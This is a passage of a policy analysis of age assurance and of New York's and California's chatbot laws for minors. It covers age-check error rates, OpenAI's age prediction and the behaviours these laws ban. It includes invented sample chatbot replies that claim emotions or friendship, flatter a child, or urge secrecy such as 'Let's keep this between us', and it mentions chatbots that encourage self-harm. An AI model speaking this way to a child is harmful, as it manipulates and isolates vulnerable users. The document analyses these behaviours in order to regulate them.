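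However, the new version drops strict age checks and lets users state their own age. A 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date would get the adult chatbot, and her parents would not be told.

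## Can rules for minors work without checking everyone's age?

Any rule that treats children differently from adults depends on age assurance, meaning some method of establishing a user's age or age band. Rules that apply to everyone, such as one that keeps memory off until the user turns it on, don't need it. A 14-year-old who enters an adult's birth date gets past a design mandate for minors as easily as a ban. But mistakes about age usually do less damage under a design mandate, because an adult mistaken for a child gets a more restricted chatbot instead of losing access.

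### What each method reveals and how it fails

Companies can ask users their age, check a document, or estimate age from a face or from how someone uses the product. They can also rely on an age that someone entered elsewhere, for instance when setting up a phone.

| Method | What the user reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date, true or false | Children enter a false one |
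| Identity document | Name, birth date and photo, often to an outside company | Some people have no document; a leak exposes who they are |
| Face estimation | A live image of the face | Estimates can be years out, which matters most near the age limit |
| Inference from use | Topics, hours and habits | Some adults behave like teenagers, and some teenagers like adults |
| Device or app-store signal | An age band, sent to each app | The band may rest on a false age, or on the age of the device's previous owner |

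Self-declaration is the cheapest and weakest way to check age. Many of the Australian children who kept their social media accounts were registered as older than they were. Ramokapane and colleagues object that companies treat a false birth date as the child's misconduct rather than as evidence of an inadequate safeguard.

An identity document gives an exact age, and a company can detect a borrowed one by comparing its photo with a live selfie. But the document also identifies the user, who may be asking a chatbot about something she doesn't want linked to her name. Many younger teenagers have no photo ID, which is a particular problem for an age limit of 16.

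California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operating system providers to ask for the account holder's age or birth date when someone sets up a device. The operating system will then send apps one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Nobody has to show an identity document or scan their face. According to Ungovr's *California*, a guide to the state's age laws, companies face civil penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

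This is still self-declaration, but it happens once, often with a parent present. A mother who enters her daughter's real age on a new phone sets it for every app, so the girl can't give each app a false age. But if the mother hands down her old tablet without changing the account, the apps will receive an adult's age band. Every developer that receives a correct signal, including careless ones, also learns that the user is a child.

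The Act covers apps, so a chatbot that a child opens in a web browser may receive no signal. AB 1856, a bill to extend the system to browsers and websites, had passed the state Assembly by July 2026 and was before the Senate.

### How accurate face estimation is

Before its account ban began, the Australian Government funded a trial of more than 60 age assurance technologies from 48 vendors. The government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* called age assurance "practical and achievable".

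The detailed results for face-based age checks are less encouraging. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports tests on school students and on "mystery shoppers", who posed as ordinary users. The table shows how often six vendors' systems judged people to be 16 or older.

| True age | Judged to be 16 or older |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
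| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

Nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed, and the pass rate for 16-year-olds was only 13 percentage points higher. The systems seem to have overestimated young teenagers' ages. If their estimates had been too high as often as too low, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed.

These averages exclude two vendors whose systems did consistently badly at this age limit. Some systems did much better than the averages, and the best misjudged age by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. The trial report gives inconsistent figures for the opposite error, turning away users who are old enough. The rates are 13.9% for 16-year-olds and 8.7% for 17-year-olds in its table, but 8.5% and 2.6% in its text.

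The testers still concluded that age estimation works, because they did not expect anyone to enforce an exact age with it. They called that expectation "a fundamental misunderstanding of the capabilities of age estimation" and recommended a buffer instead. A service for over-18s might accept people who look at least 21, refuse those who look under 15, and check everyone in between by another method. For a limit of 16, the results suggested accepting only people who look 19 or older. Many 16- and 17-year-olds would then need a second check, and some would have no document to show.

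How well a buffer works depends heavily on the algorithm. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. In one test, Challenge 25, a hypothetical service with an age limit of 18 accepts anyone the algorithm estimates to be 25 or older and sends everyone else for another check. In the updated results from August 2025, the best algorithm would have wrongly let through 1.9% of 17-year-olds, and the worst 52.2%. For 14-year-olds, the range was 0.1% to 24.6%.

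The newest algorithms are a little better. The lowest error rate in the Challenge 25 test was 1.7% in May 2026, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Differences between demographic groups were also shrinking.

The buffer means that some adults need a second check. The algorithm that let through only 1.9% of 17-year-olds would have sent 14% of adults for one, if a service had equal numbers of users at every age from 18 to 71. People aged 18 to 24 make up 13% of such a population, so almost all of the second checks would fall on them. A chatbot popular with students would have to check a much larger share of its adult users.

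Error rates also differ by sex and birthplace. One algorithm with a low overall error rate judged 22% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 0.4% of boys the same age born in East Asia. If the system mistakes a girl for an adult, she loses whatever protection the law gives minors, whether that is a ban or a safer version.

Photo quality also matters. A different algorithm made this mistake with 3.3% of girls aged 14 to 17 in photos from immigration offices, but with 17.7% in webcam photos from border crossings. The webcam photos are probably closer to what a child would take at home. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or make-up, so their figures do not measure how often someone trying to look older would fool the algorithms.

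The detailed findings from Australia's age assurance trial deserve more weight than its overall conclusion. The main report, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A*, describes performance as broadly consistent across groups, including Indigenous people. But the volume on age estimation describes lower accuracy near age limits for some women and non-white users, and too few Indigenous faces in vendors' training data. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

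### How OpenAI predicts a ChatGPT user's age

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, its model infers a user's age from how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override a stated birth date, and it can change, so OpenAI may move an adult's account to the version for teenagers after months on the ordinary one.

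When OpenAI's system cannot tell a user's age, it assumes the user is under 18, Android Authority reports. The account stays open, and the user can still ask questions and get help with schoolwork. But the teenage version may reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content promoting unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It also carries no advertisements. OpenAI has in effect adopted a design mandate with some feature bans, and it applies them to anyone whose age it is unsure about.

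An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI a birth date or an estimated age, but not the images. Once Persona has confirmed a user's age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

OpenAI admits that its age predictions are "not perfect", but its explanation of the system gives no error rates. A regulator would need to know both how many minors the system misses and how many adults it mistakes for minors, because a company can reduce either error by accepting more of the other.

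Inferring people's ages from how they use a chatbot spares most of them from showing an identity document, but OpenAI has to analyse everyone's habits to find the children. This is profiling, so under the UK's Children's Code OpenAI would need a compelling reason to have it on by default. Protecting children is probably such a reason, but it would not justify using the same age estimates to keep them talking for longer.

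### What mistakes cost under a ban and under a design mandate

An example with invented numbers shows why both error rates matter. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10% of them minors, and its age-prediction system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| Group | Number | Under an access ban | Under a design mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors the system catches | 9 million | Lose the chatbot | Get the version for minors |
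| Minors the system misses | 1 million | Use the adult version | Use the adult version |
| Adults the system flags | 4.5 million | Lose the chatbot until they prove their age | Get the version for minors until they prove their age |

The system correctly classifies 95% of adults, but a third of the 13.5 million people it flags as minors are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If minors made up only 2% of users, nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would be adults.

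The million minors whom the system misses are no better off under the design mandate, since both laws leave them with the adult version. But the mandate does less harm to adults mistaken for minors, so the company can accept more false alarms. Suppose it adjusts the system to catch 98% of minors, which also means flagging 20% of adults. The system now misses 200,000 minors instead of a million, but flags 18 million adults. Those adults would lose some kinds of role-play and get more cautious answers under the mandate, whereas a ban would deny them the service until they proved their age, which few companies or politicians would accept.

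This advantage shrinks if the version for minors is poor. If the chatbot refuses to discuss sex, drugs or suicide at all, 17-year-olds and adults wrongly flagged as minors both lose something important.

Age checks will also tend to mistake the same adults for minors more than once. A 19-year-old student who asks about coursework late at night may have the same habits as a 17-year-old. If she appeals with a selfie, she may look 17 too, so she is among the adults most likely to need an identity document to prove their age.

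### Evasion and leaked documents

In the first months of Australia's account ban, companies failing to check ages was a bigger problem than children getting past the checks. Once companies do check, people can move to services that don't. After Louisiana and other American states required age checks on pornography websites, some users turned to sites that ignored the law, according to Tech Policy Press. In the UK, sites without the required checks also drew many more British visitors in the first month of enforcement. Some minors may have found more extreme material on these sites than they would have seen otherwise. Minors can also turn to foreign chatbots or run models on their own computers, often with fewer safeguards. A design mandate gives a child less reason to leave than a ban does, as long as she finds the version for minors useful.

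Identity documents collected to check age can also be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders who attacked an outside customer-service company might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. A company can therefore accumulate sensitive documents even if it asks most users for none. In the invented example, 4.5 million adults would have a reason to send one.

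Deleting the images quickly limits the damage, but the Age Check Certification Scheme warned that some providers in the Australian trial might be keeping data unnecessarily, apparently because they expected regulators to ask for it later. Some face-estimation systems avoid the problem by running entirely on the user's phone. One vendor in the trial, Privately, sends no images anywhere and usually produces an estimate in under five seconds. Processing images on the phone protects users' privacy but does not make the estimate more accurate.

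### Whether a design mandate can avoid age checks

Supporters of design rules are right that a company can change its product without asking anyone for ID, but many of these rules apply only to minors. California's design code requires companies to estimate users' ages, although courts have blocked other parts of it. The state's feature ban for under-16s, AB 1709, could rely on the device signals from AB 1043, as drafted in July 2026. The UK's planned breaks for under-18s will also require companies to know who is under 18.

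How much age checking a design mandate needs depends on what triggers its protections. The table compares three possible triggers for a hypothetical chatbot with 10 million minors and 90 million adults as users.

| Trigger | Which minors get protection | Which adults must prove their age |
|---|---|---|
| The company has actual knowledge that the user is a minor | Those the company knows about | None, unless the company mistakes them for minors |
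| The company has not verified that the user is an adult | All 10 million, except any who pass the check by mistake | Any of the 90 million who want the adult version |
| None; safe defaults apply to everyone | All 10 million, until they change the settings | None, unless some settings are for adults only |

**Actual knowledge** is a legal test under which a duty applies only when the company knows that the user is a minor. It puts the least burden on adults, but it rewards companies for not finding out users' ages. California's law on addictive social media feeds, SB 976, currently protects users the platform knows are minors. Its separate requirement to verify ages starts in January 2027, when AB 1043 also takes effect. A company whose app has received an "under 13" signal could hardly claim not to know that the user is a minor. British data protection law already makes this excuse harder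 to use, as the ICO's fine against Reddit showed.

A company can **treat unverified users as minors** until it has evidence that they are adults, so a child gains nothing by typing in a false birth date. The burden on adults depends on how much the two versions differ. Few adults will bother to verify their age if the version for minors only lacks late-night notifications, but most may want to if it avoids every sexual or medical subject, and the rule then becomes an age check for nearly everyone. OpenAI uses a milder form of this rule, restricting only the users it predicts to be minors or cannot classify.

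**Safe defaults for everyone** require no age check, and the UK's Children's Code already lets companies use this approach. If memory is off by default, an adult who wants it can turn it on in a few seconds. Adults would lose even less from a complete ban on characters that make users feel guilty for leaving, and the ban would also protect the million minors whom the age-prediction system misses.

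A default setting that anyone can change gives a determined 14-year-old little protection. If only adults may change it, the company has to check ages, but only for users who want to change it. Some rules also cannot sensibly apply to everyone. Most legislators would not stop adults from choosing romantic role-play, and a forced break that helps a child get to bed would irritate a nurse working the night shift.

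A law can combine the triggers. It could ban manipulative farewells for everyone, turn memory and late-night notifications off by default, and require a reliable age check only when a user asks for sexual role-play or another adult feature. The company then could not send late-night notifications to a 14-year-old who lied about her age when she signed up, unless she turned them on.

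## How does New York's law define unsafe chatbot behaviour?

New York's law bans 12 chatbot behaviours with minors, or with anyone whose age the company has not checked. It is a feature ban, so a 15-year-old can still use a chatbot, but the chatbot may not flatter him, act as his friend or bring up what he confided last week. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law (S9051B) on 28 October 2026. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

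The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Associated Press report on the signing, Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, gives the same date. The date could still change if legislators amend the law. New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing changes for legislators to pass the following year, and set out those changes in an approval memo. The Senate's website lists a memo for this bill, and one news report gave the date as 1 June 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

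### Which chatbots the law covers

The law applies to "covered AI companions", a term it defines to include any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This covers ChatGPT and most homework helpers, so New York does not have to sort companions from assistants. It lets minors use any chatbot but forbids the chatbot to simulate a relationship with them. The GUARD Act would instead bar minors from using chatbots that simulate relationships.

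The law exempts chatbots that a business uses internally. It also exempts those that companies offer solely for customer service, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", provided they cannot respond on other topics. None of the 12 prohibitions, including those on sexual content and self-harm, applies to an exempt chatbot.

Education is not on the list of exemptions. Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that an open-ended tutor is not automatically exempt because a student uses it for homework. The maker of an algebra-only tutor could argue that it gives technical assistance, but the tutor would have to be unable to discuss anything else. This rewards the company for building a tutor that cannot respond when a pupil says she is miserable. The law does not make clear whether the tutor would lose its exemption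 by displaying a helpline number.

The duty falls on the operator, the company that provides the chatbot to users. The bill that Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in January, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have let injured users sue the developer of the underlying model as well. Under the final law, a small company that rents its model is responsible for its chatbot's replies, even if it had no say in how the model was trained.

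### The twelve unsafe features

An inspector could spot some breaches in a single reply, but would need to read the conversation or examine how the system works to find others. The examples in the table are invented.

| What to inspect | What the chatbot may not do | Likely breach |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was so lonely while you were at school" |
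| One reply | Claim or imply a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | "As your coach, I expect you back tomorrow" |
| One reply | Present personal opinions or make emotional appeals | "Please don't leave me tonight" |
| One reply | Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping lunch |
| One reply | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material | A sexual role-play scene |
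| The conversation | Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | Agreeing with every accusation a girl makes against her friend |
| The conversation | Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | Asking a boy who wants a translation whether he is lonely |
| The conversation | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Dodging a child's repeated questions about whether a person is typing |
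| The conversation | Encourage secrecy about the chats, isolation or avoiding help | "Let's keep this between us" |
| The system | Use health or personal information from more than 12 hours ago or an earlier session | Mentioning Monday's quarrel on Thursday |
| The system | Put user engagement above its safety guardrails | Holding back a helpline message because it tends to end chats |
| The system | Use any other companionship-simulating or deceptive feature that the attorney general names in regulations | None so far |

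**Single replies** are the easiest to check, because an inspector can open a test account and take a screenshot. The ban on seeming human rules out a lot of harmless play. It covers any human "fictional individual or character", so a French tutor that plays a café owner or a history app that speaks as a Roman senator would probably break it. The January bill would have banned all characters. The final law allows characters that are neither alive nor emotional, such as a talking calculator.

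The January bill listed "substantial physical harm to others" alongside suicide and self-harm, but the final law omits it. A chatbot that helped a boy plan to injure a classmate would therefore not breach the prohibition on promoting harm, although the company might be liable under other laws.

**The conversation** matters when a reply's meaning depends on what came before it. "You're right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong. Context can also make a forbidden reply look reasonable. A chatbot might sensibly tell a girl who is afraid of her father that she need not show him their conversation. The law still forbids this reply because it encourages secrecy about the chat, and the law makes no exception for children whose parents are a danger to them.

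A chatbot's replies count as deceptive if they have a "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. The attorney general does not have to find a child whom the chatbot fooled.

Establishing how a chatbot used personal information requires examining the system. A transcript may show that the chatbot mentioned a quarrel, but not whether it took the detail from an old note. The consultant Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the rule restricts using such information, not storing it. Brinsa adds that the law does not define a session. If a boy closes an app and reopens it ten minutes later, the chatbot may have to ignore what he said about his health before the break.

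The memory rule can make a chatbot less safe. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI policy. A child mentions her peanut allergy, then asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may stop the chatbot from using that information about her allergy to warn her.

The same problem arises with self-harm, because a company that compared a child's remarks from different days to spot danger would be using mental health information from an earlier session. The UK's Children's Code can allow this, but New York's rule does not. An exception for safety warnings would solve the problem without letting a companion use what a child said in earlier sessions to seem closer to her.

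The engagement rule has a different weakness. It forbids replies that put engagement above the chatbot's own guardrails, so it barely restricts a company whose chatbot has few guardrails. To prove a violation, the attorney general would probably need internal documents or test results showing which guardrails the company had sacrificed for engagement.

### A 15-year-old's algebra homework

Suppose a 15-year-old is using a general-purpose assistant whose operator knows his age. He has to solve 2(x + 3) = 14, but he forgets to double the 3, writes 2x + 3 = 14 and gets 5.5. He finds that this is wrong and asks for help, adding that everyone else finds this easy and he feels stupid. The assistant could reply in several ways.

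| Possible reply | Lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You doubled the x but not the 3. The left side is 2x + 6, so x is 4." | Yes | It only corrects the algebra |
| "Forgetting the second term is a common mistake, and it doesn't mean you're stupid. Try doubling the 3 as well." | Probably | He raised the feeling himself, and the reassurance is not flattery |
| "It was smart to check your answer. What makes you feel stupid?" | Unclear | The praise may count as flattery, and the question may go beyond a direct response |
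| "I hate seeing you hurt. I'm your friend, so talk to me, not your teacher." | No | It expresses an emotion, claims a friendship and discourages him from seeking an adult's help |

A good teacher might give the third reply. If the boy's classmates have been mocking him, its question about his feelings could lead him to say so. But he asked for help with an equation, so the attorney general could argue that the question was unsolicited. The company could answer that he brought the subject up.

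The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example, which Brinsa also reports, of a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be encouragement or forbidden flattery. It is more likely to break the rule against suggesting human emotions, since pride is one. The company could avoid that problem by having the chatbot tell the child that speaking up was a good idea, but people could still argue over whether this was flattery.

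Under this law, a company can face a penalty if its chatbot shows too much warmth but not if it shows too little. Its lawyers may therefore prefer the first reply, which solves the equation and ignores the boy's distress. The second reply is better for him and only slightly riskier for the company. A company could train its model on similar replies and obey the law without making the assistant cold.

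When he comes back the next evening, the assistant can probably remember that he has trouble with brackets, because an algebra mistake is hardly personal. It isn't allowed to use his remark about feeling stupid as a reason to start with an easier problem. The law lets it teach him, but calling itself "your maths tutor" would be risky because that could imply a professional relationship.

### How the feature ban becomes an age check

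Under the law, an operator may offer the 12 features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. A covered minor is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, so a company that avoids asking users their age meets the first condition but fails the second.

| User | May the operator offer the barred features? |
|---|---|
| A 15-year-old whose age the operator knows | No |
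| A person of any age whom the operator has not checked | No |
| An adult who has passed a permitted check | Yes |
| A 15-year-old who has passed a permitted check by mistake | Yes, until the operator learns his real age |

The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier draft, that the age check contradicts the actual-knowledge test. But the two can work together, because the check decides who gets the unrestricted version and actual knowledge matters afterwards. If a user passes the check and then mentions that he is in ninth grade, the company may have to withdraw the features. It could dispute whether it "knew" his age when only its software had processed the message.

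The Business Council is right, however, that the law affects adults. If a 40-year-old woman tells an assistant on Monday that she is recovering from a knee operation, it may not use that information to suggest exercises on Wednesday until the company has established that she is an adult. Until then, it also may not give her a personal opinion on her job application, even if she asks for one.

Companies could instead remove the barred features for everyone in New York to avoid checking ages under this law. That may suit a homework app, but it is much less attractive for a general-purpose assistant, since memory is one reason adults keep using the same one. Nobody has to prove their age to use a chatbot, but many adults will want the unrestricted version because the barred features include personal memory, opinions and human characters.

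The permitted age-check methods come partly from rules under the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds. The attorney general released final rules for that act in 2026, according to the sources Brinsa lists. Where such rules are not yet in effect, S9051B supplies its own requirements:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention, and the company must reasonably limit how much of the information it keeps.
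- A company may believe a user who gives an age under 18, but not one who merely claims to be an adult.
- Users must have a choice of methods, including at least one that does not rely on government identification or that keeps them anonymous to the operator.

Whichever rules apply, the company may use the information it collects for an age check only for that purpose. It must delete the information immediately afterwards unless another law requires the company to keep it.

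These requirements would probably stop companies from relying on California's device signals to identify adults, because the age on the device may be self-declared. It is less clear whether they allow the kind of age prediction OpenAI uses. If they do, most adults may never notice the check, and only those the system cannot classify will need to provide a selfie or a document. If the attorney general rejects prediction, millions of New Yorkers could face a visible age check for features they now use without one.

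For a companion app, the law comes close to an access ban. The character may not present itself as human, express feelings, remember personal matters or claim to be a friend. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026), a February announcement from Gonzalez's committee, used the word "ban" in its headline. The word fits companion apps better than general-purpose assistants, which can still explain algebra to a 15-year-old.

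### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by asking a court to order changes to a chatbot, make a company give up its profits, award damages, and impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not explain how to count violations. If 1,000 children each received one forbidden reply, the maximum penalty would be $25 million if the court counted each reply separately, or $25,000 if it treated the faulty feature as one violation.

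A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data. Losing a model could cost the company far more than a fine. But this remedy addresses how the company got its data, so it is better suited to training a model on illegally collected age-check records than to a chatbot flattering a child.

The January bill would also have let injured users sue for punitive damages. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself and he then did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. Families can still bring claims under other laws, as Adam Raine's parents have done, but S9051B gives them no new right to sue. They can submit complaints through a website that the attorney general must run.

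### Objections to the law's breadth and vagueness

Legislators addressed several of the Business Council's objections before passing the law. They removed the provision for private lawsuits and a ban on chatbots using "I", "my" and "me" to refer to themselves. The Business Council had pointed out that the ban would classify a shopping assistant as unsafe for writing "I found three options for you".

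Some of its other examples are weaker. It claimed that the rule on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", which isn't a question about emotions. It also warned that the memory limit would interfere with account preferences, but the limit applies only to health, well-being and personal matters. Its concern about accessibility is more serious. A tutoring chatbot that remembers a pupil's dyslexia is using health information, even if only to write shorter sentences. The company could probably offer a "short sentences" setting instead, as long as the setting did not record the reason.

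The Business Council also objected that "I think you did a great job on that answer" could count as a personal opinion. The final law leaves this problem in place and makes it worse by banning all flattery without defining it. The January bill barred a chatbot only from putting flattery above the user's safety, so praise for a correct answer would have been lawful. The broader ban makes it easier to take action against a companion chatbot that praises a child all day to keep him talking, but it also makes it unclear whether ordinary encouragement is legal.

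Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her organisation also asks whether one unexpected reply could make a company liable, according to Brinsa. The law forbids "design features" that generate a listed output "at any point" in a conversation. The attorney general could argue that a single reply is enough to break the law, and a company could respond that a rare error is not a feature it designed. Language models never follow instructions perfectly, so this is the most important question for a company that has tried to comply. The law gives such a company no time to correct a fault before it faces a penalty.

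Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that companies may restrict tutoring and homework tools to comply with the law, Brinsa reports. The group also says the law's vague wording raises free-speech concerns.

The sponsors have defended the law's purpose more than its wording. According to Brinsa, their memo refers to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and make those users feel guilty. De Freitas's research on how companion apps respond to farewells supports this concern. At the signing, Gonzalez said the law put "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", and Assemblymember Alex Bores called it the strongest of its kind in the country, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Neither comment helps a developer decide whether a chatbot should be allowed to tell a boy that checking his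 answer was smart.

The UK Department for Education's standards for AI products in schools cover some of the same behaviour but are easier to use, because they give examples of phrases to avoid, which developers can put straight into a test. One of these, "No one else will understand", would probably break New York's law too, since it encourages a child to isolate himself, but a developer would have to work that out from the law's general category.

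The British standards are also easier to apply, because schools already know their pupils' ages and their suppliers don't have to check the ages of millions of adults.

New York's attorney general can write regulations, so the state could clarify the law without passing another one. The regulations could give examples of permitted and forbidden replies, define a session and say whether a single isolated reply is a violation. This would bring the list closer to a behavioural specification, which is a statement of what a model must and must not do, written precisely enough to test. The prohibition on flattery is further from that standard than the one on claiming to be human, which is nearly precise enough already.

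## What does California require chatbot companies to do?

California requires companies that let children use companion chatbots to assess the risks before release, limit how long children can chat, and take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of harmful behaviour. These duties come from SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it became Chapter 190 of that year's statutes. The law mostly regulates design, but a company can avoid most of its requirements by keeping minors out.

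### Disclosure first, then a vetoed ban

The state's first chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), dealt mainly with what companies had to tell users. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis from July, the law required companies to disclose that a companion chatbot was artificial if a reasonable user might take it for a person. They also needed a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users to crisis services. If they knew a user was a minor, they had to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

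A child can dismiss a reminder and keep talking. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required outside audits, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill lost some supporters because of that change and new exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day, according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or engaging in sexual interactions. It would have applied even to chatbots that rarely did these things. No developer can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful reply, so the bill could have worked as an access ban.

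In his veto message, which the California Legislature reprinted, Newsom called the interactions "abhorrent" but objected that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". He promised to work on a new bill that built on SB 243.

The next proposal was a ballot measure. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, merged their rival measures into one, according to Common Sense Media (2026). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill a year earlier. Other child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature, and the two organisations dropped the measure, but SB 1119 built on its framework.

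### Which companies Adam's Law covers

The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which includes any system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that this probably covers some general-purpose assistants, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how it is marketed. The law exempts customer-service chatbots, some video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants and chatbots that colleges offer only for education, but it has no such education exemption for schools.

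A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. The second option is unattractive for a company with a general-purpose assistant, because it would limit adults to two hours a day until the company knew they were adults.

For apps, companies can rely on the age signal that phones and other devices will send under AB 1043. Where that signal can't establish a user's age, as on many websites, companies must meet the standard in the state's law on addictive feeds. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules under that law reject self-declared ages. California would therefore accept an age that someone typed into a phone during setup, but not one typed into a website.

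Companies that bar minors must check ages and publish how they do it, but they are exempt from the other duties. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the bill. It must still check ages. Smaller companies might also choose to exclude children, as some did in the UK.

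### Defaults, limits on replies, and alerts

For users under 18, companies must switch off memory and push notifications and limit chatting to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account will lose access to the chatbot after two hours a day, even if she is writing an essay. She can then open another company's chatbot, because the daily limit applies to each company separately.

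The final text, published by the Californian news organisation CalMatters (2026), does not count the use of information needed for a child's safety as memory. A chatbot could therefore use what a child said about an allergy to warn her later, which New York's law may forbid. The California law also seems to let companies leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if controls stop it from reinforcing conversations on risky topics, though the wording is unclear.

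OpenAI wanted the law to allow chatbots some memory of past conversations. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and notice worrying patterns, and lets teenagers continue long projects. The safety argument supports keeping a limited record of warning signs, which the law allows for users of any age, but it is a weaker reason to let a chatbot bring up everything else a child has told it.

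California's list of 14 behaviours overlaps with New York's. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking breaks. But California restricts only praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot can tell a boy that checking his algebra was smart. California's list also includes encouraging a child to hurt other people, which New York's final text leaves out. Because companies are required to take reasonable measures, one bad reply does not necessarily break the law.

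Companies may not sell a child's data or use what she confides in a chat to target advertisements at her. They may show labelled advertisements based on her age, rough location and device, or on an interest in a product that she expresses in the same session. A girl who asks about running shoes could see an advertisement for them, but the company could not add that interest to a profile of her.

Under the final text of California's law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked, connect the child directly to a crisis line such as 988, or do both. It need not notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. A parent may therefore hear nothing until the company knows that the child has seriously harmed herself or died because of the conversations. At that point, the company must notify a parent if practicable.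 Lecher (2026) describes a broader duty in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, writing that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

The duties start at different times.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Age checks, or protections for everyone |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, defaults, crisis procedures, and limits on replies, data use and advertising |
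| 1 January 2028 | The attorney general's public complaint system, due by this date |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots, for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits of smaller companies |

The law appears to leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It sets no delayed date for removing SB 243's duties towards known minors, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July. SB 243's suicide procedure stays in force throughout because it protects users of all ages.

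### How the law would handle encouragement of self-harm

Suppose a company is about to release a new chatbot model that becomes less reliable as conversations get longer. To use invented numbers, in 1,000 simulated conversations with distressed teenagers, it encourages self-harm once within the first ten messages, but 40 times by the hundredth message.

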